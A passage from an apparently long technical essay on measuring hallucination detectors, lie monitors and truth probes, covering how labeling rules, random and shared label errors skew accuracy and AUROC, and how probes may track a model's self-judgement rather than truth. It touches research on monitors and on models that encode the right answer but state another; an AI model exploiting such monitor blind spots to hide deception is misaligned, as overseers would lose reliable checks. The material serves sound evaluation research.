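| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| Sydney | hallucinated | hallucinated |

The criteria disagree only on the second row, but chat models often give answers like that one. If the experimenter wants to know whether answers are true but uses faithfulness labels, a detector's correct decision to pass the second answer is scored as a miss.

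Some experimenters ask a judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. Valjakka and colleagues class this as a faithfulness rule, because the judge does not check facts separately. The rule can also err in the opposite direction, since a judge that ignores extra detail would pass the third answer along with the second.

### Nine hundred answers labeled by hand

To measure how much the criterion matters, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA and had three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answer each one. One person labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking each against the reference first, then Wikipedia or the web if the reference didn't settle a claim. The labeler found hallucinations in 401 answers and judged the other 499 sound.

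A second person independently labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 of them, or 90.3%. Two people who labeled at random would also agree fairly often, so the study reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With p_o = 0.903 and p_e of about 0.50, kappa is 0.808, which is high for this kind of task. Kappa was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690.

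Seven judges then labeled the same answers under different instructions. Under the faithfulness instruction, a hallucination was any claim that the reference does not support, and the judge was told not to use outside knowledge. Under the factual instruction, a claim missing from the reference counted as a hallucination only if it was false. In the table, kappa measures agreement with the first labeler, averaged over the three answering models, and the other columns give the total errors across all 900 answers.

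| Judge | κ, faithfulness → factual | Sound answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations missed (of 401) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 → 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 → 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 → 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 → 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
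| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

GPT-5.4's agreement changed the most when the instruction changed. Its kappa rose from 0.306 to 0.779 on Llama's answers, from 0.240 to 0.766 on Gemma's and from 0.021 to 0.619 on Mistral's. Under the faithfulness instruction, it flagged 144 of Mistral's 147 sound answers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 28 of them under the same instruction, and its agreement barely changed between instructions.

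Taken literally, the faithfulness instruction requires a judge to flag every unsupported detail, and GPT-5.4 may have done just that. Claude seems to have applied something closer to factual correctness whichever instruction it received. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the cause, and they have no human labels for faithfulness that could show which judge followed the instruction more closely, so the results do not establish that Claude was the better judge of faithfulness. An experimenter who switched from one of these judges to the other would get very different labels with the same prompt.

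The factual instruction was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have raised agreement by itself. In a test of this, GPT-5-mini labeled all 900 answers under short and structured versions of both criteria. Kappa was 0.41 with the short faithfulness version and 0.31 with the structured one, compared with 0.71 and 0.74 for the factual versions. Structure lowered agreement under the faithfulness criterion and made little difference under the factual one, so the gain came from the criterion.

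#### Removing the extra details

If added details cause the false alarms, removing those details should stop them. Valjakka and colleagues took the 140 answers that both people had labeled sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each to its core by deleting words. Human auditors rejected two of the shortened answers. The average length of the remaining 138 fell from 48 words to 16.

Under the faithfulness instruction, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 73 of the original answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening changed 45 answers from flagged to passed and four from passed to flagged. This is good evidence that extra detail causes more than half of these false alarms, at least for this judge. The true share may be higher, because the auditors checked that the core answer had survived but not whether any extra detail remained.

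#### Overlap and entailment labels

The entailment model did far worse than the judges. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers, and its kappa never exceeded 0.06. This is roughly what we would expect from the faithfulness criterion, because a short reference rarely entails a full sentence.

ROUGE-L reached kappas between 0.35 and 0.47 after the researchers tuned its threshold on part of the human labels. The tuned thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 used in earlier papers. At such low thresholds, an answer passes if it overlaps even slightly with the reference, and ROUGE-L missed 195 hallucinations. At the conventional thresholds, ROUGE-L instead labels more correct answers as hallucinations.

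#### What the study leaves open

Even the best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with the factual instruction, disagreed with the first labeler on 112 of the 900 answers, or about one in eight. The two human labelers disagreed on about one in ten of the answers they both labeled, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be the first labeler's mistakes. Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge that they used one person's labels instead of a consensus, and that they didn't record how often the labelers had to look beyond the reference. They also limited the study to English questions with short references and to three small models.

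A length limit cut off 258 of the 900 answers, and agreement was lower on these. GPT-5.4's kappa under the factual instruction was 0.56 on the truncated answers and 0.79 on the complete ones.

The factual instruction also depends on the judge's own knowledge of whether an added detail is true, which becomes a problem when the judge knows less than the model it grades. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 relabeled answers that GPT-5 mini had labeled. Some of their disagreements were about facts that neither judge could settle from memory. Every detector's AUROC fell by 0.013 to 0.024 on average, a small drop that may partly come from the detectors having learned from GPT-5 mini's labels.

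Telling a judge model to rely on the reference doesn't fully solve this either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. If the reference is out of date, such a judge may give the right label by ignoring it. The experimenter then has some labels based on the reference and others based on the judge's training, with no record of which are which.

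### What better labels do to detectors' scores

Janiak and colleagues measured how the choice of labels affects published detectors. They collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to three sets of questions and labeled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The detectors and answers stayed the same. These are the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, with no example answers in the prompt.

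| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank (internal states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (internal states) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (how far repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
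| LogDet (internal states) | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Under ROUGE labels, the detector that scores best just flags long answers. Under judge labels, semantic entropy moves from fifth place to first. The researchers had adapted eRank as a detector themselves, and it looked promising until they changed the labels. They cite it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead people who develop detectors.

The paper's headline figure is a drop of up to 45.9%, for perplexity, whose score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper gets that percentage by dividing the drop by the lower score. Divided by the starting score, the drop is 31.5%. Guessing scores 0.5, so perhaps the most useful description is that perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing.

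This was also one of the most extreme cases. Averaged over the three question sets, Llama's scores rose slightly under judge labels, from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy. Mistral's answers were a particularly bad fit for ROUGE, which labeled 7.8% of them correct on NQ-Open, while the judge labeled 39.0% correct. With five short sample answers in the prompt, the ROUGE figure rose to 20.9% and the drop in perplexity's score shrank from 0.268 to 0.172, so overlap labels do less harm when the model answers in the same format as the reference.

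Three people also graded 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample weighted towards cases where ROUGE and the judge disagreed. ROUGE flagged 95.7% of the hallucinations, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. The paper's discussion calls ROUGE precise but prone to misses, but the paper's figures show the opposite. The judge flagged the same share of hallucinations, and 73.6% of the answers it flagged were hallucinations. These rates don't apply to answers in general because the sample overrepresents disagreements. They show that the judge makes mistakes too, so the right-hand column of the table is only a better estimate of how well the detectors work.

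### When detector and label share a bias towards length

Random labeling mistakes would not explain why answer length ranked first. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that label errors unrelated to the detectors' scores pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but, with enough data, leave the ranking of detectors intact. Errors correlated with a detector's scores can raise or lower its AUROC and change the ranking.

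Answer length produces such a pattern. One common detector uses the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens*, the pieces of text it generates one at a time. Each factor is below 1, so the product shrinks as the answer grows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer gets 0.73 and a 20-token answer gets 0.12. The detector treats the longer answer as much more suspect, even though every token in both answers has the same probability. ROUGE-L also gives long answers lower scores. When a long answer is correct, the detector flags it, its label is "hallucinated", and the experimenter counts the match as a success.

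Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods, some of which only counted tokens or characters, against seven labeling rules on four question sets and four models. The length counts competed well with real detectors when labels were based on word overlap or on similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but came last when a judge model assigned the labels.

Janiak and colleagues found length more useful than Santilli and colleagues did. When the prompt included sample answers and a judge assigned the labels, the average length of Mistral's repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.713, better than five of the six established detectors. The results may differ because Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for length to vary. If a model tends to give longer answers when it is wrong, length does help detect errors, but overlap labels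 greatly exaggerate how much.

A recall-only variant of ROUGE-L avoids the length penalty because extra words don't lower the score, but a model could then pass by listing several candidate answers. Santilli and colleagues checked seven labeling rules against human ratings of 450 answers and recommend judges instead. The raters had to decide whether each answer was equivalent to the reference and to ignore their own knowledge, so they would have had no reason to reject "Melbourne, the capital of Queensland". Their ratings therefore support using judges to match answers to references, but are weaker evidence that judges recognize true answers.

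Judges may not remove the length problem entirely. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the three best judges under the factual instruction disagreed with the first labeler on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Length probably affects a judge with a faithfulness instruction more, because longer answers tend to contain more unsupported details for it to flag. This would again somewhat inflate the score of a detector that favors short answers.

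Researchers can also make their own methods look better through their choice of labels. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi and colleagues (2025) could improve a given method's ranking by deliberately picking the labeling rule that most favored it.

Bad labels can also make a detector look useless. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four detectors on two small models. AUROCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but from 0.46 to 0.59 on TruthfulQA, where the label depended on word overlap with the listed true and false answers. Mittal and Mittal blame the labels, because about 60% of the answers were labeled true when they expected less than 30%. They may be right, but they did not relabel the answers to test this explanation. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, which a model may repeat confidently every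 time, and detectors based on signs of hesitation or inconsistency would miss those even with perfect labels. The TriviaQA scores are also unreliable, since each depends on only 5 to 12 correct answers.

### When faithfulness is the right target

Sometimes an experimenter should penalize a true but unsupported claim. If a hospital asks a model to summarize a patient's notes, a statement about the patient that isn't in the notes is a fault even if it's true, because the reader can't trace it. The same applies to systems that are supposed to answer from documents they retrieve.

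In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built TRIVIA+, a benchmark for this second kind of system. Human annotators compared each sentence of an answer with the supplied documents, which run to as many as 94,000 characters, and marked it "Supported", "Contradicted", "Not Mentioned" or "Supplementary". Sentences marked "Contradicted" or "Not Mentioned" count as unfaithful. A detector is therefore correct to flag a true sentence that the documents don't mention, although the same flag should count as a false alarm on TriviaQA.

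Faithfulness is a fairer standard here because the supplied passage runs to several thousand characters and can support most of what a good answer would contain, unlike a one-word reference answer such as "Melbourne". Chen and colleagues still used the short reference answers to find questions likely to produce hallucinations. They kept questions on which one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1, then collected answers from two more models. Even so, only 35% of the items in the finished benchmark contain hallucinations.

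## How much does a wrong label change a measured score?

Random label errors usually lower a good monitor's score, and simple formulas give the size of the loss. But if a monitor makes the same mistakes as the labelers, its score can be too high.

### Accuracy

A monitor that gives one of two verdicts matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong. Let *a* be the monitor's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If label errors are unrelated to the monitor's errors, the two are both right on a(1 − e) of the items and both wrong on (1 − a)e of them, so

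observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a(1 − 2e) + e

Suppose a monitor is right 85% of the time and 6% of the labels are wrong. It loses 5.1 points where it is right and the label is wrong, and gains 0.9 points where both are wrong, so it scores 80.8%. An experimenter who knows *e* can recover the true figure:

a = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.808 − 0.06) / 0.88 = 0.85

With the same labels, a perfect monitor scores 94% and a monitor that guesses still scores 50%. Label errors lower the scores of better monitors more, and they can hide nearly all progress among the best ones. With 3% of labels wrong, a monitor that errs on 1% of items has a measured error rate of 3.9%, and one that errs a tenth as often has a measured error rate of 3.1%. Label errors had a similar effect on the arithmetic problems in SVAMP, where Vendrow and colleagues counted an average of 18.8 errors per model before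 they cleaned the benchmark and 4.3 afterwards.

The formula applies only to two-way verdicts. If a model writes short answers, a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong reference, so the 0.9-point gain mostly disappears and the score is closer to a(1 − e), or 79.9%.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by flipping 15% of the test labels in TRIVIA+, their benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. A judge model's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 66.4%, close to the 67.4% that the formula predicts. The accuracy of SelfCheckGPT, a detector that compares repeated answers, fell from 75.7% to 57.8%, well below the predicted 68.0%. The researchers had set its threshold to maximize F1 rather than accuracy, and if they reset it using the flipped labels, that would explain the extra loss.

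### AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of cases, one from each labeled group, so the effect of wrong labels depends on the error rate in each group. Let α be the share of cases labeled positive that are really negative, and β the share of cases labeled negative that are really positive.

- If both labels are right, the monitor ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUROC.
- If one label is wrong, both cases belong to the same class, and the monitor has a 50% chance of ranking them in the order the labels imply.
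- If both labels are wrong, the pair is the wrong way round, and the chance is 1 minus the true AUROC.

Weighting these three outcomes by how often they occur gives

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(true AUROC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this result in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. With 5% wrong labels in each group, a true AUROC of 0.98 becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.932, and a perfect monitor scores 0.95.

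In this formula, α and β are the fractions of each labeled group that are mislabeled. They are easy to confuse with the labelers' error rates, which can be very different. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations and labelers get 5% of each kind wrong. They label 95 hallucinations and 45 sound answers "hallucinated", so α is 45/140, or 32%. The 860 answers they label sound include 5 hallucinations, so β is 5/860, or 0.6%. With these labels, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.84. If half of the answers had been hallucinations, the same error rates would have given it an AUROC of 0.95.

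The formula also assumes that the mislabeled cases are a random sample of their true class. It no longer holds if labelers mostly make mistakes on borderline answers that are also hard for a monitor to rank. If the errors are random, every monitor's lead over guessing shrinks by the same proportion, so the order of the monitors stays the same, as Santilli and colleagues also showed. Menon and colleagues prove the same for balanced error, the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates, and give evidence that few other measures share this property.

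Even when wrong labels don't change how two detectors rank, they make the ranking harder to detect. In the example with 100 hallucinations, a gap of 0.03 between the detectors shrinks to 0.02, which could easily be chance with a modest number of test items.

### When lies are rare

A small error rate can do great damage when the monitor is looking for something unusual. Suppose 100 of 10,000 statements are lies, and the labels are wrong for 1% of the lies and 1% of the honest statements. One lie gets the label "honest" and 99 honest statements get the label "lie". A perfect monitor would produce this table:

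| | Label: lie | Label: honest |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the statement | 99 | 1 |
| Monitor passes the statement | 99 | 9,801 |

*Recall* is the share of positive cases that a monitor flags. Here it appears to be 99 out of 198, or 50%. The experimenter would conclude that the monitor misses half of all lies, although all 99 apparent misses are honest statements. The monitor's measured accuracy is 99% and its measured AUROC is 0.75.

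A perfect monitor's apparent recall is 50% whenever the label error rate equals the share of lies. If 5,000 of the 10,000 statements had been lies, the same 1% error rate would have left apparent recall at 99%. Tests with equal numbers of lies and honest statements are therefore much less sensitive to label errors than tests on realistic traffic, where lies may be rare.

Lies mislabeled as honest affect *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. If labelers overlook 50 of the 100 lies but never mislabel an honest statement, the perfect monitor has a measured recall of 100%, but half of its flags count as false alarms.

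### When the monitor repeats the labelers' mistakes

If 60 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a monitor that is always right scores 94%, while one that copies the labelers, mistakes included, scores 100% even though its true accuracy is 94%. The less accurate monitor gets the higher score, and the scores alone don't show that the ranking is wrong.

A more general formula covers both cases. If *s* is the share of all items on which the monitor and the label are both wrong, then

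observed accuracy = a − e + 2s

When errors are independent, s = (1 − a)e and the formula reduces to the earlier one. A monitor's measured accuracy is too high whenever it repeats more than half of the wrong labels. Measured accuracy can't differ from true accuracy by more than *e*, whatever the pattern of errors, so with 6% of labels wrong, the monitor that is right 85% of the time could score anything from 79% to 91%.

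Shared mistakes distort other measures even more. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated a classifier that is right on 80% each of positive and negative cases. The example has 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and 10% of the labels are wrong. In the last column, the classifier repeats every label error.

| | Correct labels | Independent errors | Shared errors |
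|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 74% | 90% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 94% |
| Precision | 31% | 35% | 65% |

Foody also simulated a classifier that was right only half the time, with 30% of the labels wrong and the classifier making every one of the same errors. Those shared errors were scored as correct, so the classifier appeared to be 80% accurate.

These cases are extreme by design. In the TRIVIA+ experiments, Chen and colleagues also tested more realistic mistakes. Besides the random flips, they made two sets of test labels with human errors by replacing some final labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed with them. One set used scattered disagreements, and the other used all the disagreements of particular annotators. In another set, a judge model assigned every label, and about 25% were wrong. The table gives the measured accuracy of three detectors.

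| Test labels | Judge | Same judge, with examples | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.9% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| 15% flipped at random | 66.4% | 65.6% | 60.5% |
| 15% wrong, scattered disagreements | 70.7% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| 15% wrong, particular annotators | 72.4% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Assigned by the judge | not tested | 93.0% | 68.5% |

The human errors lowered the scores less than random flips did. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree on hard items, where detectors also make mistakes. The judge repeated 36% to 42% of the human errors, compared with 22% of the random ones, according to the general formula.

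The 93.0% measures how consistently one judge answers two similar prompts. The second detector is the same judge with three examples added to its prompt, and it repeated about 88% of the wrong labels. If its errors had been independent of the errors in the labels, it would have scored 62%. An experimenter who saw only the last row would think hallucination detection was nearly solved. The labels also made the fine-tuned Mistral model's score too low, so they exaggerated the gap between the two detectors from 1 point to more than 24.

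### Do corrected labels change the ranking?

If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, each monitor's score can be off by at most *e*, so two monitors can swap ranks only if their true accuracies differ by less than 2*e*. A 6-point lead in true accuracy is therefore safe when 3% of the labels are wrong, but no lead is safe when half of them are.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, gave an early example of such a reversal, though a more limited one than the title suggests. To find label errors in ten datasets, they used a program to flag suspicious items and had five crowd workers review each one. They then compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking essentially unchanged.

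The reversal appeared when they scored the models only on the images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet-large, a big model, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. Some reversal is unavoidable on these images, because a model that matches the wrong label can't also match the right one. The search method probably added to the reversal, because a ResNet-50 model flagged the images and proposed the new labels, which gives similar models an advantage.

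Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labeled images at random to imitate a dataset with more errors. When the share of mislabeled images rose from 2.9% in the original test to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. The study does not settle why. One possibility is that larger models learn the labelers' habits along with the task, and another is that developers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the original labels.

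In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited items from BIRD, a benchmark for systems that turn a question into a database query, and found faults in more than half of them. For example, one question covers grades 1 through 12, but its reference query also counts kindergarten. They corrected 100 randomly chosen items and retested 16 systems. Some systems moved by as many as nine places in the ranking, and one called CHESS rose from seventh to first as its score went from 62% to 81%.

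The small sample of 100 items is unlikely to explain the change in ranking by itself. With the original labels, the systems' ranking on those items correlated at 0.85 with their ranking on the full benchmark, where 1 means identical order. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.32. The researchers also rewrote some unclear questions, so part of the change may reflect how well the systems handle clearer wording.

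*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that rankings changed much less among 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. When the scoring also accepted corrected answers, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, but the old and new rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.90. Under stricter scoring, the top ten models moved by at most two places.

Even so, the corrections reversed one of the benchmark's findings. Effective robustness is how much better a model does on a hard test than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict. For 22 models trained on images with captions, it was −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with the corrected ones. Conclusions that depend on the scores themselves can therefore change even when the ranking is stable.

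### Errors in training labels

Truth probes and some hallucination detectors also learn from labels, and random mistakes do much less harm there. The simplest probe of Marks and Tegmark, the difference between the average activations μ⁺ and μ⁻ for true and false statements, shows why. Suppose a share α of the statements labeled true are really false, and a share β of those labeled false are really true. If the mislabeled statements are otherwise typical, the two averages become

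- labeled true: (1 − α)μ⁺ + αμ⁻
- labeled false: βμ⁺ + (1 − β)μ⁻

and the difference between them is (1 − α − β)(μ⁺ − μ⁻). The probe points in the same direction as before and is only shorter. With 5% errors in each group, every score shrinks by a tenth, so the order of the statements and the AUROC stay the same. This holds for averages over many statements. With few examples, the errors also make the direction less precise.

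The averaging fails if the mislabeled statements have something in common. For example, if labelers tend to mark long answers as hallucinated, the difference between the averages will include a component for length, and more training data with the same bias will not remove it.

Experiments with random flips generally fit this account. *HaluNet* (2025), which trains a hallucination detector on a model's internal signals, reports a stable AUROC with 5–20% of the training labels flipped and a clearer drop at 30%. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports almost no change even with half of the labels flipped. But binary labels carry no information when half are flipped at random, so this result shows that the detector hardly uses its labels and is little evidence that it can average out mistakes. The paper concludes that labels from a judge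 with 80–90% accuracy would do no meaningful harm. This is plausible for a detector that barely needs labels, but random flips are a poor test of the claim because a judge's mistakes are not random.

Chen and colleagues measured how wrong training labels and wrong test labels affect the same detector, the fine-tuned Mistral model. With clean labels for both training and testing, its accuracy was 72.7%. When they randomly flipped 15% of the training labels and kept the test labels clean, its accuracy was slightly higher, at 73.2%. Randomly flipping 15% of the test labels cut its measured accuracy to 60.5%. Training on labels with human or judge errors reduced its accuracy to between 68.4% and 70.1%, which suggests that systematic errors in training labels do more harm than random ones. The evidence is mixed, though, because F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by a similar amount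 whether the training labels had random, human or judge errors.

More data can help a detector learn from noisy training labels, but a larger test set with the same error rate does not raise the score a perfect monitor would get. If 6% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect monitor will score about 94% on a thousand items and almost exactly 94% on a million. Northcutt and colleagues therefore recommend high-quality test labels even when the budget allows only lower-quality training labels.

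Many experimenters also use a third set of labels, the validation set, to choose between methods or settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared several kinds of probe while flipping up to half of the labels. The researchers normally chose the best probe by its validation score, but in this experiment the validation labels were corrupted too, so they compared two probes chosen in advance instead.

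### Correcting a score

You can use the formulas to calculate the true score from the measured one, but most of them need an error rate that the test does not provide. Menon and colleagues point out that α and β can't in general be worked out from the faulty labels alone, so the experimenter has to make further assumptions or check a sample of labels by a better method.

| To find | With random label errors, the experimenter needs |
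|---|---|
| Which monitor has the higher AUROC | no error rate |
| Which monitor is more accurate | no error rate, if both classes have the same one |
| A monitor's true accuracy | *e* |
| A monitor's true AUROC, or its false-positive and false-negative rates | α and β |

The corrected figure is sensitive to the assumed error rate. A measured accuracy of 94% becomes 96.8% if 3% of the labels are wrong, and 100% if 6% are. A measured accuracy of 97% with 6% wrong labels becomes 103%, which is impossible, so either the assumed error rate is too high or the monitor shares the labelers' mistakes.

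The same method can correct a model's score on a factuality evaluation when a judge decides which answers are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two rates: q₁, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and q₀, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share *p* of all answers, the model's true accuracy is estimated as

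θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

A judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 gives a model with 50% true accuracy a score of 60%, and a model with 90% true accuracy a score of 84%. The score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 40 points to 24.

People have to label some answers to measure q₀ and q₁, and a small sample leaves considerable uncertainty. If this judge accepted 70% of the answers in a very large test set, the formula would give a true accuracy of 67%. With q₀ and q₁ measured on 100 incorrect and 100 correct answers, the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy would extend about 8 points either way.

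*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is little better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. If q₀ and q₁ are both 0.55, an error of one point in *p* shifts the result by ten points. The paper also notes that reusing the two rates for another model assumes that the judge treats both models' answers alike. This assumption failed badly in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, where GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness instruction flagged 98% of Mistral's sound answers but 67% of the sound answers from the other two models.

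Rare failures cause a further problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handled customer transactions reported no failures in one batch. If the judge never raises false alarms, the formula divides zero by its detection rate and returns zero, however many failures the judge misses. The paper concludes that, without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate.

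All of these corrections assume that the monitor doesn't share the labels' errors. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several correction methods on simulated data, and all of them performed poorly when the two tests tended to err on the same patients, a case they were not designed for. Foody notes that methods for shared errors exist, but that the correction is harder. To correct a monitor's measured accuracy, an experimenter would need to know *s* as well as *e*, and the monitor and the label agree on the items counted in *s*.

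## What does a truth probe follow when the model and the label disagree?

A truth probe can learn the wrong property even if all of its training labels are right. Most correct answers in a training set are ones the model would also call correct if asked, and they are often the answers the prompt called for. A probe that tracks the model's opinion, or the answer the task calls for, can therefore score about as well on such data as one that tracks truth. The difference shows only on items where the truth differs from the model's opinion or from the answer the task calls for.

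### Early probes and the word "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier to estimate from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and tested it on topics outside its training data. Such probes often judged facts slightly more reliably than the model did when asked directly. Some researchers compared this gap to deception, as if the model encoded the right answer but gave another. But in later tests on several models, most of the disagreements occurred where the probe or the model's own answer was uncertain.

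In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe and a second probe that learns without labels. Both failed to generalize in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on affirmative statements did not work on statements containing "not".

Marks and Tegmark suggest that this happens because a model may represent how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France. Close association goes with truth in "The city of Paris is in France" but with falsehood in "The city of Paris is not in France". If a probe is trained only on affirmative statements, its labels don't distinguish association from truth. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to the city statements had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but the correlation was −0.63 for the negated versions.

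Training on both kinds of statement improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) similarly found that a direction learned from affirmative statements alone mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the statement is negated, and that adding negated statements separates the two. The paper's classifier distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

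Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction that their simplest probe finds. They added the direction to LLaMA-2-13B's activations while the model processed false statements. Adding a direction fitted on ordinary and negated city statements moved the model's true-or-false output 85% of the way from its usual value for false statements to its usual value for true ones. The direction therefore affects the model's output, which a correlation alone would not show.

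That still doesn't establish that the direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their data can't separate "true" from "commonly believed". Their stated aim was to find out whether a model believes a statement, and for statements like theirs, belief and truth nearly always coincide.

### Crossing correctness with self-judgement

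Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for answers where a model's opinion disagreed with the answer key. The study tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on math problems and on questions about which actor played a given film character.

1. Have the model answer each question eight times, and keep only questions with at least one right and one wrong answer.
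2. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random, and record the activations at the last token of each.
3. In a separate turn, ask the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".
4. Count the answer as endorsed if "Yes" gets at least 70%, and as rejected if it gets at most 30%. Discard the pair if either judgement falls in between.

Because the activations come from before the model sees the follow-up question, they can't simply encode its reply. The result is four groups.

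| | Endorsed by the model | Rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the answer key | A: right, endorsed | B: right, rejected |
| Does not match | C: wrong, endorsed | D: wrong, rejected |

If a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 and then gives "Yes" a probability of 86%, the answer goes in group C.

Lu averages the activations in each group, which gives μ_A, μ_B, μ_C and μ_D, and computes three directions from them:

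- mixed: W_mix = μ_A − μ_D
- self-judgement: W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2
- correctness: W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

The self-judgement direction comes from comparing answers the model endorsed with equally correct answers it rejected. The correctness direction comes from comparing right and wrong answers that the model judged the same way. The mixed direction is the sum of the two, so an experimenter who compares right, endorsed answers with wrong, rejected ones gets both at once.

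Groups A and D can't show whether correctness or self-judgement matters more, because a probe that tracks either one ranks A above D. The two properties conflict in groups B and C, so a probe that tracks correctness should score answers that are right but rejected above answers that are wrong but endorsed, and a probe that tracks self-judgement should do the reverse.

Lu also fitted a fourth direction without the self-judgements. Like Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe, it is the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. The table gives the chance that each direction ranks a wrong answer the model endorsed above a right answer it rejected, averaged over the model's middle and later layers (layers are the successive stages in which it computes its activations). A probe that tracked correctness would score below 0.5. In each row, Lu fitted the directions on one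 kind of question and tested them on the other.

| Model | Fitted on, tested on | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction | Right minus wrong, judgements ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math, films | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films, math | 0.670 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
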